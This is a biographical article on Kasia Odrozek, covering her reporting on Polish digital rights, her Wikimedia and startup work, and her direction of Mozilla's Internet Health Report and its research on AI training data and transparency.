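# Kasia Odrozek: career and work on openness and accountability in AI

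## Education and work before Mozilla

Kasia Odrozek is a researcher and adviser on artificial intelligence (AI) governance and data ethics. She comes from Poland, built her career in Berlin, and for several years directed the Insights team, the Mozilla Foundation's research and publishing unit. She has since left that post and works as an independent adviser, according to *Kasia Odrozek*, her speaker profile for re:publica, a Berlin conference on digital society.

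The Mozilla Foundation is a US non-profit that owns the maker of the Firefox browser and runs research, grants and campaigns on the internet and AI. Much of Odrozek's work there, and nearly all of her earlier work, relates to openness in a fairly specific legal sense. Copyright normally requires people to ask before they copy someone else's text or photograph. With an open licence, the author gives everyone permission in advance to use, change and share the work for any purpose, without paying a fee, as long as they follow the licence's conditions. Wikimedia Deutschland, the German association that supports Wikipedia, usually calls these "free" licences. Open knowledge is the broader idea behind them, that people should be able to read, reuse and pass on information freely, as they can with Wikipedia.

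### Education

Odrozek's published biographies all mention law but otherwise differ on her background. Global Voices, an international community of bloggers for which she wrote, lists her studies in Germany as law and "cultural science". An older staff page, Mozilla Foundation's *Kasia Odrozek*, describes her as a lawyer and sociologist. MyData's *Kasia Odrozek* (2020), a speaker profile for a conference on personal data, gives her background as law, political science and product management, and re:publica uses the same wording.

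These descriptions may all refer to the same studies, since cultural science at German universities often includes some sociology and politics, and Odrozek learned or at least practised product management at work. None of the biographies gives a university, degree or year, and none mentions work as a lawyer.

### Reporting for Global Voices

Global Voices lists eighteen articles by Odrozek, dating from around 2011 to 2016. Six are about Polish abortion law, and most of those cover the "Black Protest" of 2016. Five are about digital rights, including four on the dispute over the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA).

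ACTA was a treaty meant to set international standards for enforcing intellectual property rights. On 19 January 2012 the Polish government announced that it would sign a week later. Odrozek's first article on the subject, Global Voices' *Poland* (2012), appeared on 22 January. In it she reported the view of digital rights groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation that the treaty would bring new criminal sanctions, which would push internet companies into monitoring and censoring what their users do. She translated Polish bloggers for readers abroad. One worried about a machine that registered every step he took online, and about the cost to internet providers, which customers would end up paying. Another had asked ministry officials what they would do if parliament refused to ratify a treaty that Poland had already signed, and was told that "it would put us to shame." Odrozek also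 explained that the Polish signature changed nothing by itself because the European Parliament could still reject the treaty, a point many protesters seem to have missed.

Odrozek opposes the government's plan in the article, calling it "another backstabbing development in the fight for free Internet" in the first sentence. Near the end, she asks whether it isn't disappointing that Poles must rely on EU politicians to protect their rights. She quotes no one who defends the treaty.

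Her follow-up a few days later is more even-handed. It opens with the minister responsible for digital affairs, Michał Boni, who insisted that ACTA changed neither Polish law nor the rights of internet users, and that it was too late to back out of a process Poland had joined in 2008. Odrozek reported that more than 900 Polish websites had gone dark in protest and that over 1,000 people had gathered in Warsaw. She also included criticism of the protests from Maciej Gajewski, a technology blogger whose attacks on the treaty she had quoted in the first piece. Gajewski complained that most protesters had no idea what ACTA was about, and that hackers shutting down government websites made the movement look ridiculous to older voters. Odrozek did not rebut him, though in the same article, as Global Voices published it, she chided the world's media for keeping silent about the protests.

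Poland signed ACTA on 26 January. *Poland signs copyright treaty that drew protests* (Gera, 2012), an Associated Press report on the signing, described online censorship as something the protesters feared, whereas Odrozek had more or less expressed that fear as her own in her first article. In early February, after thousands of mostly young Poles had protested in the streets, the government promised to freeze ratification. That June, Odrozek reported from an anti-ACTA rally in Berlin.

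Her article on the Polish surveillance law, *'Hands Off Our Privacy'* (Global Voices, 2016), is more thorough, and much of it explains the law. The lower house of parliament had passed the law on 15 January 2016, under the new Law and Justice government. Police and secret services could already access telephone records. The law extended their access to internet data and let them fetch it over secure direct links to providers, both to prevent and detect crime and for ongoing investigations. Surveillance could last up to 18 months, and the person under surveillance would not learn of it.

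Odrozek singled out the question of who checks the police. She followed Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights organisation, which considered the lack of court control worse than the speed or scope of access. Under the law, officers did not need a warrant. The services only had to report the number and type of their queries every six months, and a court could then check some at random. A late amendment removed the content of online conversations from these access rules, but they still covered contacts, logins, visited websites and other metadata (data about a communication rather than its content).

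She described the origins of the law fairly. The Constitutional Court had struck down the older rules in 2014, the previous government had failed to fix them, and a deadline of 6 February was approaching. She quoted the interior minister, who said the services needed such tools for the NATO summit and the Catholic World Youth Day that Poland was to host that year, and a governing-party deputy who ranked safety above privacy. In the last line, she wrote that she found it hard to regard the bill as "best Polish practice in the field." Two days after the article came out, thousands of people demonstrated across Poland, according to Euronews' *Poles protest against government surveillance plans* (2016).

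The Committee for the Defence of Democracy, known by its Polish initials KOD, was one of the groups behind those demonstrations. That May, Odrozek (2016) interviewed three of its members in Berlin for *Global Voices Interviews Activists From ‘Defense of Democracy’ Committee*. She wrote that Poles were divided over the group, with admirers comparing it to the workers' defence committee of the communist years and opponents calling its members traitors. She put turnout at its most recent march at between 45,000 and 240,000, "depending on who you ask".

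As a reporter, Odrozek was openly an advocate. She translated and explained, usually from the protesters' side, but her later articles give readers enough information to disagree with her.

### Wikimedia Deutschland and the Attribution Generator

During these years Odrozek also worked for Wikimedia Deutschland as an adviser and product manager. The best-documented part of that job is her work on the Attribution Generator, a small web tool that generates the credit line for a picture taken from Wikipedia.

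Most such pictures are under copyright and have been released on conditions, though people who reuse them often assume that "free" means free of obligations. A common licence is Creative Commons Attribution-ShareAlike, or CC BY-SA. According to Wikimedia Commons' *Hinweise lizenz wiki*, anyone who reuses a work under this licence must give appropriate credit, link to the licence and indicate any changes. Under the ShareAlike condition, an altered version must also carry the same licence. A reuser who leaves out the credit has broken the conditions, and without the licence the copy may be a copyright infringement. Some copyright owners had exploited such mistakes, and a reuser could face a penalty for an honest one, according to *The right attribution in just a few clicks*, a chapter of Wikimedia Deutschland's 2016 annual report.

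A complete credit line can be very short. Wikimedia Commons' *Credit line* gives the model "Marble Lady by John Doe / CC-BY-2.5", which contains the title, the author and the licence. A magazine that crops the picture before printing it also has to mention the change and, because readers can't click a link on paper, print the address of the licence.

The tool handles these variations. The user pastes in the image's web address, and the tool compiles the licence information. The user then indicates whether the image will appear online or in print, whether they have altered it, and whether it will appear alone or with other images. The tool uses these answers to generate the notice, which the user copies and places as close to the image as is reasonable, or in the picture credits of a book or the closing credits of a video.

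According to its own page, Wikimedia Deutschland's *Attribution Generator* handles a fixed list of Creative Commons licences, and its explanations follow German copyright law. It does not cover exhibitions, broadcasts or live performances, and it does not replace a lawyer's advice.

Wikimedia Phabricator's *KasiaWMDE*, the log of Odrozek's account on the task-tracking system that Wikimedia's software teams use, shows her part in this work. She opened the account in May 2015, and the logged activity runs from 20 November to 9 December of that year, almost all of it on "Release 2.0" of the Attribution Generator. In the entries she does a product manager's work, writing and ranking tasks, adjusting the texts, testing what the developers had built and closing finished tasks. On 25 November she reported that the copy button flashed but copied nothing in two browsers on a Mac, and that on a Windows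 laptop it copied the credit line without its links. The licence requires a link, so a user who pasted that line could have broken the terms the tool was meant to help them meet. A week later she apologised to a developer because the lawyer had changed the list of compatible licences again.

She also looked after a search gadget for Wikipedia's categories, which German-speaking volunteers had put on a wish list.

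Wikimedia Deutschland launched the Attribution Generator in March 2016 and added an English version in July. People had generated 16,000 credit lines with it by the time of the annual report, although the association admitted that the website needed to become better known. The tool shows who made a photograph, which licence covers it and what a reuser must do. Odrozek's later work raised the same questions about the billions of pages that companies use to train AI models.

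### TapeWrite and the funding of audio publishers

After Wikimedia, Odrozek moved to startups. Truthout's undated author page, *Kasia Odrozek*, describes her as advising technology companies on product and management. Global Voices describes her as building an audio startup in Berlin, which later biographies identify as TapeWrite.

TapeWrite hosted audio for free. Publishers uploaded a recording and pinned "cards" with text, quotations or pictures to moments in it, and listeners could comment on, bookmark or share the cards. *Tool for journalists*, a short review on the trade site Journalism.co.uk, compared the platform's aim to what Medium had done for blogging. TapeWrite made the same comparison in its tagline, "Medium for your ears", when Iqbal presented the platform on Product Hunt, a website where people show each other new software (*TapeWrite*).

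In that discussion, Borja Rojano and Gabor Lieber answered questions as co-founders, and Odrozek's name does not appear. MyData calls TapeWrite "her startup", while re:publica says she led product strategy and developed alternative funding models for audio publishers. It is unclear when she joined and how much of the original idea was hers.

Podcasters at the time fixed adverts into the recording. In the podcast *Borja Rojano*, Rojano argued that this served nobody, because listeners in Europe heard offers they could not take up, advertisers paid to reach them anyway, and publishers could sell the space in an episode only once, at a price based on a guess about future downloads. TapeWrite tried or considered several alternatives. It planned to serve adverts alongside the audio and screen them for relevance, and it let publishers put Amazon affiliate links on their cards, so that they would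 earn something when a listener bought a product. Rojano had larger hopes for a paywall that would let independent publishers sell premium episodes to a small but loyal audience. In the Product Hunt thread that Iqbal had opened, he conceded that the platform needed good content to attract listeners and listeners to attract good content. There is no record of which of these models, if any, Odrozek designed.

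According to MyData, Odrozek received a Google News Initiative grant with the startup TapeWrite. The profile omits the amount, year and programme. Google had several programmes, and the largest in Europe may have been the Digital News Innovation Fund. Blecher (2019), in *Digital News Innovation Fund*, reported for Google that the fund had backed 662 projects in more than 30 countries by March 2019. It is uncertain whether TapeWrite was one of them.

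### Zebras Unite in Berlin

Rojano had also pitched TapeWrite to a Dutch venture capitalist and published the conversation as an episode. Venture capitalists buy shares in young companies. They expect many of them to fail, so the few that succeed have to grow enormously and then be sold or go public. This model is a poor fit for a small audio platform meant to survive on ten loyal listeners per publisher.

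Odrozek later founded the Berlin chapter of Zebras Unite, a movement that four American founders, Astrid Scholz, Mara Zepeda, Jennifer Brandel and Aniyia Williams, had started in 2017. tbd*'s *Don’t be a Unicorn, be a Zebra* explains that the name plays on "unicorn", the startup world's word for a company worth a billion dollars or more. Zebras, unlike unicorns, are real, and the movement uses the word for companies that want to both make a profit and serve a purpose. Startup City Hamburg's *Zebras or unicorns* reprints the four founders' criticism that venture capital rewards "quick exits over sustainable growth" and shareholder profit over shared prosperity.

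Zebras Unite's *Berlin Chapter* repeated that criticism, describing an "exploitative" startup culture, and put special emphasis on funding for women and for founders from underrepresented communities. The chapter's organisers also pointed members to other sources of money. These included revenue-based financing, in which a company repays its investors from its sales and does not have to sell itself, and the Prototype Fund, a public German programme for software in the public interest, which Odrozek later advised.

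That page doesn't name a founder, but the Prototype Fund, Mozilla and re:publica all credit Odrozek with founding the chapter. Ten people came to the first meetup in December 2019, and the chapter's online group later grew to more than a hundred members. By then Odrozek was already at Mozilla.

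## From project manager of the Internet Health Report to director of insights

Odrozek's first documented job at Mozilla was managing production of the Internet Health Report, Mozilla's report on the state of the internet. She held that job by April 2018 and was directing the Insights team by December 2020. The report's subject narrowed from the whole internet to AI over the five editions Mozilla published between 2017 and 2022.

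### Posts and dates

It is unclear when Odrozek joined. She was still closing tasks for Wikimedia in December 2015, and TapeWrite came after that. Mozilla published a prototype of the report in January 2017 and the first full edition on 10 April 2018. The 2018 *Internet Health Report* lists her as project manager in its credits. Work on an edition normally began the summer before, so she may well have started in 2017.

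A 2018 version of Mozilla's wiki page on the report lists Sam Burton as director of Insights, and FutureEverything's undated *Profile* of Burton gives the same title. Odrozek was still project manager when the Mozilla Foundation's *Internet Health Report 2019* came out in April 2019. That November the team made a short special edition on smart homes, Mozilla's *Privacy Included*, which lists both Burton and Odrozek on the editorial team, without titles. The first dated page that lists Odrozek as director is the MyData profile for a conference session on 10 December 2020.

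Odrozek was therefore promoted between April 2019 and December 2020, probably after November 2019. These dates fit a later version of the wiki page. According to that version, Burton and Mark Surman, the foundation's executive director, led the earliest editions, and Odrozek later led the report with J. Bob Alotta, the vice president for global programmes.

### How the team made the report

Mozilla divided its coverage into five issues: privacy and security, openness, digital inclusion, decentralization and web literacy. Openness included censorship and internet shutdowns as well as copyright and open-source software. Digital inclusion covered who is online, at what speed and price, and in which languages. Decentralization was largely about how much of the internet a few companies control, and web literacy was about whether people have the skills to use the internet well.

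In 2017 Mozilla asked the public to propose and vote on ideas for what it should track, and planned for research advisers to pick 10 to 20 indicators (*How would you measure the health of the Internet?*, 2017). More than 800 people took part, and Mozilla ended up with almost 30 topics, which it promised to return to every year. Each topic had to be worth measuring, be possible to measure, and have reliable data available.

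The team then worked on a yearly cycle. From June to December it gathered ideas, invited contributions and did the research. It finished the text and design between January and March, launched the report in April, and spent the following weeks promoting it and reviewing feedback. Anyone could send in research or ideas, or host a local discussion using a guide from Mozilla. Writers, lead reviewers and research partners took part by invitation. More than 200 people contributed directly to the 2018 edition by writing, reviewing, researching, discussing or designing. The open calls continued for later editions, and in June 2020 the Insights team was preparing a public call for questions, according to Mozilla's *Foundation/Weekly Priorities/2020-06-28* (2020).

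Odrozek ran this process, and Solana Larsen, the editor, was responsible for the report's content. The 2018 wiki page listed Larsen as the contact for outsiders with questions about the report's vision and content, invited contributions, or relevant research. Odrozek was the contact for questions about timelines, milestones, the budget and who was working on what, and for anyone who didn't know whom to ask.

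Internal task lists show the same split. Mozilla's *Foundation/Weekly Priorities/2018-07-16* (2018) lists Larsen as completing a first draft of the content outline for 2019 and Odrozek as showing colleagues a concept for the public call for ideas. *Foundation/Weekly Priorities/2019-02-25* (2019) lists Odrozek as working on the communications plan with two others. She also presented the project in public. *Stefan Baack*, a speaker page from the British civic technology charity mySociety, announces a talk by Odrozek and Baack, the team's data analyst, on what it means for the internet to be healthy and how to measure it.

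Mozilla's *Library*, an online catalogue of its publications, lists Odrozek as an author for the 2018, 2019 and 2022 editions of the Internet Health Report, but it seems to list the staff team for each edition. The editions' own credits are more specific, and they never name Odrozek as editor or as the writer of a particular article.

### The editions of 2018, 2019 and 2020

The 2018 edition contained around 50 articles and data visuals across the five issues. It appeared as the United States Congress was preparing to question Mark Zuckerberg about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the Facebook data of up to 87 million people. In Mozilla's *A Scandal, a Napkin and the Health of the Internet* (2018), Surman wrote that the team had argued for weeks over the angle of its main article on misinformation. He finally wrote a sum on a napkin, in which mass data collection,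 precisely targeted adverts, bots and fake accounts, Facebook's hold on news distribution and poor web literacy added up to "fuel for fraud and abuse".

The napkin shows that the report was good at connecting problems that each had their own experts and campaigners. The article explained how one problem contributed to the next. But the sum has no numbers, so a reader could not tell whether targeted adverts mattered more than fake accounts, or which a government should deal with first.

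In Mozilla's *It's Complicated* (2019), Surman wrote that governments had caused 188 documented internet shutdowns in 2018. Some had begun to slow the internet instead, until a single tweet took hours to load, which is easier to deny than a shutdown. Among the positive developments, he listed the €50 million fine that Google had received in France for breaking European data protection law. An academic press also published the 2019 edition of the report as a book, under an open Creative Commons licence.

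AI was now one of three "spotlight" topics, next to digital advertising and city governments. The article, "Let's ask more of AI", began with Stefania Druga, a researcher who teaches children to program AI and had studied how 450 children in seven countries deal with smart toys and home assistants. She found that the children understood more than their parents thought, including that a machine can only learn from the data it has. The article called for everyone else to have the same understanding of AI and the same say over what it does. It criticised Amazon and Microsoft for selling facial recognition to police and immigration authorities despite documented errors and risks for people of colour. It also quoted Meredith Whittaker, co-founder of the research institute AI Now, who dismissed company ethics boards as "ethics theater" because there was no evidence that they could veto a product.

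The 2020 edition was the first to credit Odrozek as director. It came out in January 2021, on the 11th according to Mozilla's *2020 Internet Health Report* (2021) and on the 28th according to Fortune (2021). Fortune's date is more likely right, because Fortune reported the release as news that day and Mozilla's catalogue also misdates the 2018 and 2019 editions by about a week.

This time the three main articles covered racial justice, gig work and the secrecy of large platforms, and all of them dealt with data and AI. Fortune listed racial bias built into AI systems first among the threats Mozilla named. The edition also collected 100 healthy and 100 unhealthy moments of the year from more than 100 people, with a note that their views were not necessarily Mozilla's. One of its few widely repeated figures, from Mozilla itself, was that use of the Firefox browser rose almost 15% overnight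 as countries locked down in March 2020. *Mozilla Took the Internet's Vitals & the Results Are Concerning*, a magazine article, reports this figure and treats Firefox as a stand-in for the whole internet, which is a rough measure because only a small share of people online use Firefox.

### "AI in Real Life" and the IRL podcast

By then the Mozilla Foundation had narrowed its own programmes to "trustworthy AI", its name for AI that leaves people in control and holds companies accountable. The report followed with its fifth and last edition, "AI in Real Life", which was published on 18 July 2022 and was the first on a single subject. Mozilla's *Internet Health Report* (2022) centres on who has power over AI and who is shifting that power. Mozilla wrote it for people who build AI or influence AI policy, whereas in 2018 it had written for activists and for professionals working on any of the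 five issues.

The main conclusion of Mozilla's *AI in Real Life* (2022) was that the growing gap between those who benefit from AI and those it harms had become the top challenge to the health of the internet. Mozilla's *Internet Health Report* (2022), a web page of facts and figures, supplied the evidence, nearly all of it from other people's research.

Some of the figures are about who shapes AI research. Developers measure progress by testing AI models on shared datasets called benchmarks. Over half of the benchmark datasets used across more than 26,000 research papers came from 12 institutions and companies in the United States, Germany and Hong Kong. Large technology companies also funded nearly half of the most influential papers on machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data.

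Mozilla then argued that popular datasets consist largely of material scraped from the internet, which skews English, American, white and male, and that language models such as OpenAI's GPT-3 reproduce racist and sexist stereotypes largely because of their training data. This is plausible, but the benchmark figure doesn't prove it, because it covers the data researchers use to test models, not the data GPT-3 learned from. Some datasets serve both purposes, but Mozilla moves from testing data to training data without saying so.

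Other figures concern users and workers. About 90% of Facebook's users lived outside the United States, but in 2020 only 13% of the hours spent labelling and deleting misinformation went to other countries. Labelling one hour of video by hand for a self-driving car could take hundreds of hours, and companies often send such work to low-wage countries. An estimated 40% of gig workers earned less than the local minimum hourly wage.

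These numbers vary in quality. The estimate of up to a billion surveillance cameras, one for every eight people, seems to go back to a 2019 newspaper story whose headline described the billion as "just around the corner". In Mozilla's study of YouTube, the platform had recommended 71% of the videos that participants regretted watching. But the participants had volunteered to report bad videos, so they may not be typical viewers. The percentage also means little without the corresponding figure for all the videos they watched.

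The other half of the edition was a podcast, IRL ("in real life"), an existing Mozilla show that the team brought back with colleagues at Firefox. Bridget Todd presented five episodes, one every two weeks, and the production company Pacific Content handled the sound. Todd and the team spoke to 19 people in a dozen countries. The episodes covered surveillance and warfare, the power of delivery and ride-hailing apps over their workers, places missing from digital maps, election disinformation, and bias in healthcare data, according to the Mozilla press release.

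The format suited the second question better than the first. Statistics can show that power over AI is concentrated, but only a person can explain how they built something different or why they decided not to build it. Mozilla chose the nineteen guests because it admired their work, so their accounts can't show how common such projects are or whether they last.

More than 150 people contributed to the edition's recommendations. The credits list Odrozek as director of Insights, with Larsen again as editor, Neha Ravella as project manager and Alotta as executive producer. Fernandez (2022) covered the findings for the trade site TechRepublic in *Top challenge to internet health is AI power disparity and harm* and interviewed Larsen. Odrozek had worked for an audio startup before Mozilla, but it is not clear whose idea the podcast was.

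The podcast continued after the report ended. Its seventh season began in October 2023 and credited five people, including Odrozek. In it, Todd met people who build technology and put "people over profit" in AI. Mozilla said the season also covered regulators. By this time the team was also doing its own studies of AI.

### What "internet health" can and cannot measure

Mozilla's prototype *Internet Health Report 2017* (2017) describes the internet as an ecosystem and a "living entity" in which poor health in any part affects the whole. Larsen hoped that the term "internet health" might one day be as common as "global warming" (Mozilla, 2017).

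Internet health is harder to measure than global warming. Anyone can check temperature records to see whether this decade is warmer than the last, but no single quantity measures internet health, and its five issues can move in opposite directions. If a billion people come online through the services of two or three companies, digital inclusion improves and decentralization gets worse. Mozilla never said how to weigh one against the other, so it could not say whether the internet had become healthier overall.

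The Internet Health Report didn't really try to give an overall diagnosis of the internet. The 2019 introduction warns that it is "neither a country-level index nor a doomsday clock", and Surman's verdict that year was "it's complicated". VentureBeat (2019) likewise described the edition as a call to action and not a bill of health. This is honest, but it leaves out much of what readers would expect from a report on "health". Requiring reliable data for each topic also made it harder to cover some of the most important ones. Mozilla admitted in 2017 that disinformation and hate speech, which people felt most strongly about, were hard to measure, and said that it would look for qualitative sources. Once the report covered only AI, it could no longer follow the almost 30 topics from year to year, so it never built up enough years of data to show a trend.

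Mozilla was usually open about its bias. The report's mission statement says that it "articulates Mozilla's voice and opinions" and that its "opinionated stance" rests on research and evidence. The 2018 edition nevertheless calls itself "independent". Mozilla makes a browser that competes with those of Google, Apple and Microsoft, so it has a commercial as well as a political interest in the case against big technology companies. That doesn't make the figures wrong, and most came from outside researchers, but Mozilla chose which to include. The report is useful for finding good evidence and seeing how problems connect, but less useful for judging the strength of the opposing case.

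Most of the published criticism came from readers of the prototype, who sent over 400 comments and emails. Larsen summarised them in May 2017. Nearly everyone liked the idea, but readers found the "prognosis" for each issue unclear, wanted more advice on what to do, and were disappointed that the website did not meet accessibility guidelines. One reader commented on the launch post on Surman's blog (Surman, 2017) that a web page called "Internet Health Report" already existed. In MIT Technology Review's *The Internet Is Sick* (2017), Ellery Biddle of Harvard's Berkman Center welcomed the attempt to bring together issues that advocacy groups often treat in isolation. Biddle was also advocacy director at Global Voices, which later translated the 2018 edition, and is listed as a contributor to that edition and the next two.

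The sharpest disagreement was about language. Quite a few readers objected that Mozilla had presented the dominance of English online as a bad thing. Larsen held to that view and replied that the team needed to explain better why languages matter. Mozilla published the 2018 edition in English, French, German and Spanish. From 2019 on, it published the report only in English, though it planned to have parts of the 2020 edition translated into French and Spanish.

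## Research on AI transparency and training data under Odrozek's direction

After the last Internet Health Report in July 2022, the Insights team mostly did its own research on AI. Odrozek directed this work but wrote little of it.

### The team and its three fields

By early 2024 the team had eight members. Mozilla listed Odrozek as its leader, Solana Larsen and Kenrya Rankin as editors, Stefan Baack and Ramak Molavi as researchers, Maximilian Gahntz as policy researcher, Neha Ravella as project manager and Eeva Moore as responsible for engagement. The team researched and made recommendations on transparency (whether outsiders can find out how an AI system was made), data governance (who decides how data may be collected, used and shared) and equity.

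Odrozek co-wrote one study, reviewed another, and is not credited on some of the other publications. It isn't clear how much say she and the researchers each had in choosing the subjects.

*Movement Building Landscape Analysis*, published in October 2022, is both a research study and a planning document. It surveys organisations working on AI and social justice as possible partners for the Mozilla Foundation. Mozilla credits it to Rankin, Odrozek, Matthew Stempeck and Jacqui Howard.

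Gahntz wrote the data governance guide *Is that even legal?*, published in February 2023. It is for people building alternatives to the usual arrangement, in which the company that collects data alone decides how to use it. Gahntz starts from the view that the data economy is unfair but can be fixed. The guide followed a series of studies for Mozilla's Data Futures Lab. Odrozek co-wrote the first in May 2020 with Larsen, Jonathan van Geuns and Ana Brandusescu. That study described seven alternative approaches to data governance, with examples of each.

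For *AI Transparency in Practice* (March 2023), Molavi and Jesse McCrosky consulted people who build AI systems and reported what works and what doesn't when they try to make those systems transparent. The software consultancy Thoughtworks contributed practical advice.

### Stefan Baack's study of Common Crawl

The team's most detailed study of training data, *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024), came out on 6 February 2024. It exam​ines Common Crawl, a small non-profit that copies billions of web pages and gives the copies away. Baack thanks nineteen people for reviewing the study, including Odrozek.

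Gil Elbaz founded Common Crawl in 2007 after leaving Google, where he had come to worry that the company's data might give it a monopoly on innovation. He wanted researchers and small firms to have the kind of data only a search engine company could collect. For most of its history, the archive was used by academics. Then developers began to build large language models (LLMs), which learn to produce text by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) across enormous amounts of writing. By 2023, Common Crawl held more than 9.5 petabytes of data and had three employees.

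To learn how the archive is built, Baack interviewed two of them, the director and the main crawl engineer, and read the organisation's website, slides and mailing list. Common Crawl keeps a database of web addresses, about 25 billion in August 2023, and publishes a crawl of three to five billion of them every month. It chooses them by scoring each web domain on "harmonic centrality", a measure of how easily one can reach the domain by following links from all the others. In the standard version, every other domain adds one point to the score if it links to the domain directly, half a point if it is two links away, and a third of a point if it is three links away. Common Crawl includes the domains with high scores and takes more pages from those that score higher. It adjusts the scores to favour pages that it has never fetched or hasn't fetched for a while, but about half of each crawl still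 consists of addresses from earlier crawls.

The engineer chose the method because it keeps out a lot of spam. It also leaves out sites that few others link to, including many by and for marginalised communities, though nobody decided to exclude them. Common Crawl's servers are in the United States, so it often receives the English version of multilingual websites. Facebook and the New York Times block it from most or all of their pages. It never copies a whole domain, not even Wikipedia. The engineer told Baack that it is "absolutely not true" that the archive contains the entire web.

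Common Crawl removes almost nothing except spam. It keeps hate speech, for example, because somebody may want to study it. Developers therefore have to filter the archive before they train a model on it, and Baack describes four common techniques. They keep only pages in certain languages, usually English. They remove pages or lines that break simple rules, such as pages containing a forbidden word. They train a classifier, a small AI model that keeps pages resembling a collection they consider good. They also delete duplicates.

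Most developers download a version of the data that someone else has filtered. One of the two most popular is Pile-CC, made by EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that builds open models and datasets. EleutherAI extracted the text, removed everything that wasn't in English, and trained a classifier on web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted at least three times. It then kept the pages that were similar enough to these, setting the threshold to get the amount of data it needed. Reddit's users, who are mostly male and white, thus helped define good writing for many later models. Google filtered the other version, C4, with simple rules, including a list of "dirty" words. The list also removed harmless pages by LGBTQ people, while thousands of machine-translated Japanese patents stayed in the dataset.

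To find out how many models depended on the archive, Baack examined 47 LLMs published between 2019 and October 2023, taken mainly from two academic surveys that were being kept up to date. He left out image generators and models that were only adaptations of others. He read the paper accompanying each LLM and noted whether the developers had used Common Crawl, and which version. They had done so for 30 of the models, or 64%. The true share may well be higher, because the developers of some prominent models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2, disclosed nothing about their training data. The figure also doesn't account for how much of each model's training data came from Common Crawl.

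Common Crawl supplied more than 80% of the tokens in the text OpenAI collected for GPT-3, the model behind the first ChatGPT. During training, OpenAI drew more often on smaller sources it considered better, which reduced Common Crawl's weight in the training mix to 60%, according to OpenAI's paper on GPT-3.

Baack thought the archive had done real good. University groups and small companies could train LLMs without first having to crawl the web, and outsiders can inspect a filtered version of a public archive, which they can't do with a company's private collection. He weighed these benefits against the toxic and biased material that the filters miss, the mass of copyrighted text, and the habit of treating a mostly English sample as if it were all human knowledge. His evidence is much better on how the archive works than on how it affects models. He did not interview AI developers or test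 how different training data changes a model, so he relied on other people's research for those effects.

### What Baack asked for, and Common Crawl since

Baack wanted Common Crawl to be more open about its finances, its governance and the gaps in its data, and to let communities suggest pages that its crawler would not reach by following links. He also suggested changing its terms of use to require anyone who trains an LLM on the archive to say so. The Attribution Generator, which Odrozek worked on at Wikimedia, had helped people meet a similar condition for pictures. Baack asked developers to filter out racism and misogyny as well as pornography, to document their filtering, and to support independent groups that would maintain filtered versions and correct them when critics found faults. In the long run, he hoped developers would rely more on datasets compiled by hand and on fair terms.

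Common Crawl's director disagreed about where the filtering should happen. He told Baack that people should not change what an LLM does by "ripping pages out of the internet", and should instead intervene where the data is used. He has a point, since a cleaned archive would be useless to a researcher measuring hate speech. But his approach depends on developers filtering carefully, and Baack had found that many reused an old version unchanged. One of Baack's smaller suggestions would suit both of them, because Common Crawl could label pages by language and publish ratings of how toxic its data is without deleting anything.

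In its press release, Mozilla (2024) framed the study around a responsibility shared by Common Crawl and developers, but its campaigners targeted only the developers. Their petition based on the study, *Tell OpenAI, Google, and Microsoft*, asked those three companies and Meta to disclose what they train their AI tools on.

Baack's percentages describe models that are now more than three years old, and there is no equally careful count for 2025 or 2026. In August 2026 researchers in Dublin read the training-data summaries that EU law now requires of AI companies, and most of the companies named Common Crawl as a source, according to AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). The companies did not say which of the dated crawls they had used, so nobody can check whether a particular page was included. The archive has also become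 more controversial. In 2025 the Atlantic reported that it ignored paywalls and blocks, as AI Accountability Lab notes, whereas Baack had written that it obeys websites that tell its crawler to stay out.

### Mozilla's case for openness

Also in February 2024, Mozilla published *Accelerating Progress Toward Trustworthy AI*, a longer statement of its position on AI. The report, by Surman, Bdeir and three colleagues, updated a 2020 Mozilla paper and asked for public comments. Odrozek and Gahntz are among its eighteen contributors, but no part is marked as Odrozek's.

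The paper mainly argues that openness and competition make accountability possible. Leading AI companies had stopped publishing their research and begun to sell access to their models, while large technology companies invested in the most promising newcomers. If a few companies keep their models closed, independent researchers can't examine them and customers have no alternative. The paper compares this to the late 1990s, when Microsoft nearly monopolised web browsers and Mozilla responded with Firefox, whose code anyone could read and change.

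The comparison is only partly convincing. Volunteers could help write a browser on their own computers, but training a model like GPT-4 took thousands of chips that could cost up to $30,000 each. The paper recognized this and called on governments to fund computing power for public research and local startups. Without such help, openness lets small companies adapt large companies' models but hardly lets them compete in making new ones.

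On safety, Surman and colleagues called themselves "AI realists", between those who want no regulation and those who fear for humanity's survival. They admitted that openness does not make a model trustworthy. When the French startup Mistral released an open model in September 2023, researchers quickly got it to give instructions for making bombs, and Mistral's founder said that safety was the job of those who build applications. Surman and colleagues replied that people can abuse closed models too, and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. The first point is true, but a company can still fix or withdraw a closed model after someone abuses it, while it can't recall an open one that thousands of people have downloaded.

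The case is stronger for training data. Yet Baack had found that some developers, including Meta, called their models "open" but would not describe their data, so scrutinizing it apparently required a law.

### The EU's training-data summaries

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can do many kinds of tasks, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they trained them on. The rule also covers open-source models, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*. The Act gave the AI Office, part of the Commission, the job of writing the template for the summary.

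In June 2024, a year before that form existed, Mozilla and the think tank Open Future published their own version. *Sufficiently detailed?* (Warso, Gahntz and Keller, 2024) first sets out who needs the information. Zuzanna Warso of Open Future was the lead author, and Gahntz was a contributing author. Baack gave feedback. The paper does not mention Odrozek.

Copyright provides the clearest case for disclosing the sources of training data. EU law lets companies copy works for data mining if they have lawful access and the owner has not opted out. A photographer who has opted out can't tell whether a company respected this unless the company says where it got its pictures. Warso and colleagues wrote that such information also matters to people whose personal data is in the training material, scientists who want to repeat an experiment, victims of discrimination who need evidence for a complaint,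 and smaller companies looking for good data. They argued that companies should not be able to use trade secrets as a blanket excuse for withholding information that people have legitimate reasons to know.

Under their demanding blueprint, a company would list every dataset and its share of the total. For scraped material, it would name the top 5% of web domains, or the top 100,000, separately for text, images and video. It would also say who had licensed data to it, whether the deals were exclusive, and how it had filtered the data, including the cut-off points. According to Open Future's *Sufficiently detailed summary* (2024), the two organisations revised the blueprint that September after a workshop with experts from industry, universities and civil society.

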